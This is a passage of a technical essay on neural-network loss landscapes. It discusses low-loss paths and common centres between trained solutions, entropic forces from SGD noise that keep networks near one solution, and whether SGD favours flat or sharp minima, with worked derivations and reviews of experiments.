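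Suppose the targets are P and Q. In solution A, neurons 1 and 2 imitate P, and neurons 3 and 4 imitate Q. In solution B, neurons 1 and 4 imitate P, and neurons 2 and 3 imitate Q. A and B have a centre in which neuron 1 imitates all of P, neuron 3 imitates all of Q, and the other neurons are zero. In a third solution, C, neurons 1 and 2 imitate Q, and neurons 3 and 4 imitate P. The three solutions have no common centre, because no neuron imitates P in all of them.

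The required width therefore grows quickly with the number of solutions. For M = 10, the guarantee of Lin and colleagues reaches 95% at about 550 neurons for two random solutions, 5,300 for three and 530,000 for five. If each spoke may bend once, 50 neurons are enough for any five solutions. In the experiments, five solutions had centres in networks of ordinary size, so the straight-spoke bound greatly overestimates the width needed for solutions found by training.

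A single centre cannot reach every possible solution, however wide the network. In the linear network with output (a·b)x, take the solutions a = b = (1, 0, …) and a = b = (−1, 0, …). On the straight line from the first to a centre (a, b), the product is

(1−t)² + t(1−t)(a₁ + b₁) + t²,

which equals 1 throughout only if a₁ + b₁ = 2. The line from the second solution requires a₁ + b₁ = −2. Lin and colleagues prove that such failures are exceptional, because two randomly chosen solutions of a wide enough linear network almost surely have a common centre.

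*Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* goes further and conjectures that, in a wide enough network, straight low-loss paths connect a single centre to every solution SGD can reach, once the neurons of each solution are suitably reordered. Finding a centre for five chosen networks is much weaker evidence than this conjecture needs.

### Should we call them separate local optima?

Wilson (2025), a co-author of both the 2018 curve paper and the simplex paper, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that it is a misnomer to call trained solutions local optima. He writes that the solutions found in practice are "all connected together", and that the networks along the connecting curves make different predictions instead of being symmetric copies.

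The measurements support the conclusion that, for the image classifiers tested, the old picture of solutions in isolated valleys is wrong. Benton and colleagues joined seven solutions in one low-loss shape, and Lin and colleagues joined five through one centre. The ensemble experiments with curves also show that predictions change along a curve.

The objection to the term "local optimum" is weaker. A local optimum only has to be at least as good as its immediate surroundings, so there could still be a shallow optimum at each end of a curve with a barrier of 0.018, like the ResNet-164 curve. The dimension count rules out isolated perfect solutions in the cases it covers, but a weight penalty can leave small networks with isolated solutions. The claim that all solutions are connected is stronger, and it remains a conjecture even for solutions from one training recipe.

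Wilson is right that no loss barrier separates connected solutions. But Di Carlo and colleagues argue that regions connected by a low-loss path can still be "effectively disconnected" for training with noisy steps.

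## Why training does not drift along the connecting path

In practice, a network trained with SGD settles near one solution, even when a path of constantly low loss joins it to another. Constant loss along the path does not keep the network near either solution, and SGD keeps moving where the average gradient is zero, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. The network could therefore wander from one solution to the other.

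Training does not drift along the connecting path partly because the learning rate usually falls during training. Di Carlo and colleagues end their runs at 1/625 of the starting rate, so the late steps barely move the weights. Another reason is that a low-loss region has a huge number of directions, at least 950,000 for the million-weight classifier in the previous section. A random walk spread evenly over them covers only about a thousandth of its total distance along any one direction.

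These facts would make the drift slow and without a consistent direction. Di Carlo and colleagues argue that noise also pushes the network back towards the end it came from, because the low-loss region is narrower in the middle of the path.

### How noise produces a force

Their model has two variables. A particle moves in a valley with loss

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²,

where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from its floor, and g(y) > 0 is the stiffness, which sets how steeply the walls rise. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, so without noise a particle there never moves. With noise, it follows

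dx/dt = −g(y)x + noise,

dy/dt = −½g′(y)x² + noise.

The noise has a strength T, called the temperature. In a direction with no force, the mean squared distance covered in time t is 2Tt.

The push along the valley depends on x². It therefore points the same way on both sides of the floor, towards smaller g, and does not average out. If the particle moves across the valley much faster than along it, we can average over x while holding y fixed:

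1. The mean of x² changes at the rate −2g⟨x²⟩ + 2T, so it settles at ⟨x²⟩ = T/g.
2. Putting this into the second equation gives an average force of −½g′(y)·T/g(y), which equals −(T/2) times the derivative of ln g(y).
3. The particle therefore moves along y as if it were in the effective potential V_eff(y) = (T/2)·ln g(y).

The paper prints T·ln g(y), omitting the factor of ½ that comes from V. The printed force therefore has the right direction but twice the correct strength. The ½ follows from the equilibrium distribution, which is proportional to exp(−V/T). Integrating it over x gives √(2πT/g), so the probability of being at y is proportional to 1/√g(y), which equals exp(−V_eff/T) only if V_eff includes the ½.

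For example, let g(y) = 10^y and T = 0.01. At y = 0.5, g is 3.16 and g′ is 7.28. The particle is typically about 0.056 from the valley floor, and the average force along the valley is −0.0115, even though the floor is flat. Physicists call such a force entropic because it arises from the particle having more room to fluctuate where the valley is wider, and it vanishes without noise.

### What a rise in stiffness costs

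A tenfold rise in stiffness raises the effective potential by (T/2)·ln 10, or about 1.15T. This is hardly a barrier, since the particle is only about 3.2 times less likely to be at the stiff point than at the flat one.

However, a network has many stiff directions, and their penalties add up. If twenty directions each become ten times stiffer, the total penalty is 23T, which makes the stiffer point ten billion times less likely. Doubling the stiffness of 100 directions gives a penalty of 35T. Confinement therefore requires many directions to stiffen together.

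On a perfectly flat floor, the temperature affects how fast the particle drifts but not where it ends up, because T cancels in exp(−V_eff/T). If the loss also varies along the path, the particle favours low values of

L(y) + (T/2)·Σᵢ ln gᵢ(y),

which combines the loss on the floor with the stiffness in every direction. Suppose that T is 0.0001 and that 50 directions become half as stiff towards one end. The second term then falls by 0.0017, so noise can carry the particle uphill if the loss rises by less than that. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes a similar trade-off for SGD at any fixed learning rate, with a temperature that rises with the rate.

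### The noise in SGD

Di Carlo and colleagues treat the temperature T as roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites measurements in which T depends on the training settings in a more complicated way.

SGD noise is also stronger in stiff directions. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, assume that its variance in each direction is gᵢ/B, where B is the batch size. The larger noise then cancels the effect of the stiffer walls, and the mean squared distance from the floor is η/(2B) in every direction, where η is the learning rate. The average force becomes −(η/4B)·Σᵢ gᵢ′, so the effective potential is

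V_eff = (η/4B)·Σᵢ gᵢ.

The sum is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the stiffnesses in mutually perpendicular directions.

When noise is equal in every direction, only the relative change in each direction's stiffness matters. With SGD-like noise, the absolute change matters, so a few very stiff directions can have more effect than hundreds of mildly stiff ones.

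In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) derive both cases from one theorem for very small learning rates, and find that the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate. Di Carlo and colleagues use a final learning rate of 0.00016. Even if we count their momentum of 0.9 as a tenfold increase in the rate, 1/η² is about 390,000 steps, but the last stage of their training lasts about 3,900. Any substantial drift must therefore happen earlier, while the learning rate is still high.

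### Stiffness along paths between trained networks

To test whether real paths have this shape, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNet-16-4 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and joined pairs of them with AutoNEB. They estimated the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue at each pivot of the path.

Both measures of curvature rose sharply away from the ends of the path. The loss fell between the first and second pivots and then stayed about constant while the curvature kept rising, so the falling loss alone cannot explain the increase in curvature. On one path, the leading eigenvalues were also estimated from 1,024 training examples, and the whole measured spectrum shifted upwards. This matters because a barrier requires curvature to rise in many directions.

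The search itself could cause part of the rise. The solutions trained for 200 epochs and the pivots for at most 25, so noise had much less time to move the pivots to flatter weights. Calatrava and colleagues roughly halved the rise in loss beside a Bezier curve by searching for flatter surroundings, which suggests that AutoNEB's paths may be stiffer than necessary.

The length of the weight vector may also contribute. Wide ResNets use batch normalisation, so multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by a positive number c leaves the outputs unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by c². Averaging two unrelated solutions shortens the weights to about 0.71 times their original length, which would double this curvature halfway along the straight line. AutoNEB starts from that line, and its pivots may remain shorter than the endpoints. Measuring the length of the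 weights along the path would show how much this matters.

### Networks released in the middle of the path

The most direct evidence for the force is an experiment in which Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks at points along one of these paths and trained them with a modified SGD:

1. Take 15 ordinary SGD steps.
2. Move the weights to the nearest point on the path.
3. Repeat.

Returning the network to the path after every step would remove the effect, because each step would start from the valley floor, where x = 0 and noise has not yet produced any push along the valley. Fifteen steps at a learning rate of 0.02 are enough for directions with a stiffness above about 3 to reach most of their usual spread. For less stiff directions, the experiment probably understates the force.

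With a batch size of 16, the networks moved back towards the nearer end of the path, and those that started deeper inside it took longer. The slow random drift described above cannot explain this, because a random walk would have gone in either direction. Near the end of the path, the networks' loss even rose, since the loss is higher at the solution than at the second pivot.

The return was faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates, as expected of a force that grows with the noise. Di Carlo and colleagues plotted the results against the number of steps times the learning rate, so longer steps alone do not explain the faster return at larger learning rates.

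For networks released at the second pivot, the time to return seemed to grow exponentially with the batch size B. In the simplest theory, the entropic force is proportional to 1/B, so the time should grow only in proportion to B. I suspect the uphill stretch explains the difference. The slope of the loss there opposes the entropic force, which shrinks towards the size of that slope as B grows, so the return slows down more than proportionally.

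Networks trained with Adam or momentum slid back faster than those trained with plain SGD. For momentum, this may be partly due to a larger effective learning rate, because at the usual setting of 0.9 each gradient contributes about ten times as much total movement as it does in plain SGD.

### Networks that share their early training

Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated Frankle and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-20 networks that shared their first k epochs of training. The loss barrier on the straight line again vanished for large enough k. However, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian still rose in the middle of the line at values of k for which the loss was already nearly flat. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, for both ResNet-20 and the deeper ResNet-110.

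This experiment removes one of the doubts about AutoNEB, because a straight line involves no search that could have picked an unusually stiff route. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that loss barriers dominate early in training, and that curvature matters more for where the network ends up.

That conclusion depends on how the two barriers are compared. The comparison divides the highest value on the line by the lowest, for both the loss and the curvature. The loss ratio is larger for small k and the curvature ratio for large k, but these ratios do not measure how hard the barriers are to cross. In the two-variable model, doubling the stiffness adds 0.35T per direction to the barrier, while a rise in loss adds its full amount at any temperature. At a low temperature, a tiny loss barrier can therefore matter more than a large rise in curvature. The finding that the curvature barrier lasts longer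 is well supported, but its importance depends on the temperature and on how many directions stiffen.

### Training without the projection

When Di Carlo and colleagues left out the step that returns the weights to the path, SGD moved the networks away from it in other directions. The experiment therefore measures the force along one chosen path and does not show that SGD without this step returns to the same solution. Other paths with less curvature could still join the two solutions, and Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that both AutoNEB and straight lines favour particular kinds of path.

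Unconstrained SGD can move a long way through the low-loss region while the learning rate is high, even if it does not reach a separately trained solution. Wei and Schwab trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate of 0.1. At thousands of points during training, they took the current network and trained it further with full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, until its loss was very low. After the first few epochs, a straight low-loss line connected each resulting network to the next. The validation loss varied along this route, so the network was changing.

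Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used a similar method to find when a network settles in one region. They trained a small network on MNIST, switched to full-batch gradient descent at different times, and compared which test images the resulting networks got wrong. Switching early led to networks that made different mistakes, while every switch after a certain "freezing" time led to networks that made similar ones.

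They repeated this for many learning rates and batch sizes, with 20 runs each. Stronger noise delayed the freezing and led to flatter solutions, though test accuracy varied only weakly. They think rising loss barriers stop the network from moving between valleys. They measured barriers by interpolating between solutions, which does not rule out a curved path around the barriers. In these accounts, noise helps a network leave stiff regions early in training and later keeps it from entering them.

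### Curvature depends on how the weights are scaled

Two networks that compute the same function can have different curvature. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that a linear change of coordinates can set the trace of the Hessian to any chosen value while the relative sizes of the eigenvalues stay the same. This is a serious objection to using curvature to predict how well a network will do on new data. Di Carlo and colleagues reply that SGD takes its steps in the coordinates of the network's actual weights, so the Hessian in those coordinates governs its motion.

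I think this reply is right, and the two-weight model illustrates it. Where the loss (ab − 1)² is zero, the only nonzero eigenvalue of its Hessian is 2(a² + b²). This is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but only 4 at (1, 1). All three points compute the same function, yet noise pushes the weights towards (1, 1). The middle of this path is flatter than its ends, so noise helps to connect the two solutions instead of separating them. Curvature therefore doesn't rise along every low-loss path, and has to be measured on each one.

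Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) prove a general version of this in *Neural Thermodynamics*. Batch noise and finite step sizes affect rescaled copies of a network differently, even though the copies have the same loss. Copies that differ only in the order of their neurons are all affected in the same way, so noise cannot bias training toward one of them over another.

### When noise favours stiffer weights

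Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that SGD favours weights at which the gradient varies least from batch to batch. These are the flattest weights only under certain conditions, so the curvature of a path does not always determine which way noise pushes the weights.

A small linear network shows the difference. It has one input, always 1 or −1, one hidden neuron with incoming weight a, and two outputs with outgoing weights b₁ and b₂. The first output should equal the input and the second should be zero, so the solutions are b₁ = 1/a and b₂ = 0, for any nonzero a. With half the squared error as the loss, the trace of the Hessian is

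1/a² + 2a²,

which is lowest, at 2.83, when a⁴ = 1/2. Suppose now that the training labels contain random errors with variance s₁ on the first output and s₂ on the second. For a batch of one example, the gradient noise is

s₁/a² + (s₁ + s₂)a²,

which is lowest when a⁴ = s₁/(s₁ + s₂). If the two variances are equal, this is the flattest solution. If s₂ is 99 times s₁, then a² = 0.1 and the trace is 10.2, more than three times the minimum. The general formula that Xu and colleagues prove for deep linear networks gives the same 10.2.

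They also found that uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) likewise conclude that SGD noise typically favours flat regions but can favour sharp ones.

A stiff stretch in the middle of a path therefore does not by itself establish an entropic barrier. The experiment in which networks slid back is better evidence because it measured the drift directly. But it covered only one path between two image classifiers, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have repeated it on a language model.

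Di Carlo and colleagues hypothesize that entropic barriers may also keep SGD away from solutions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Their paper leaves this for future work and reports no experiment that tests it, although the abstract of one of their talks presents it as a finding. Testing it would require measuring which way noise pushes a network along a path from a solution that does well on new data to one that does badly.
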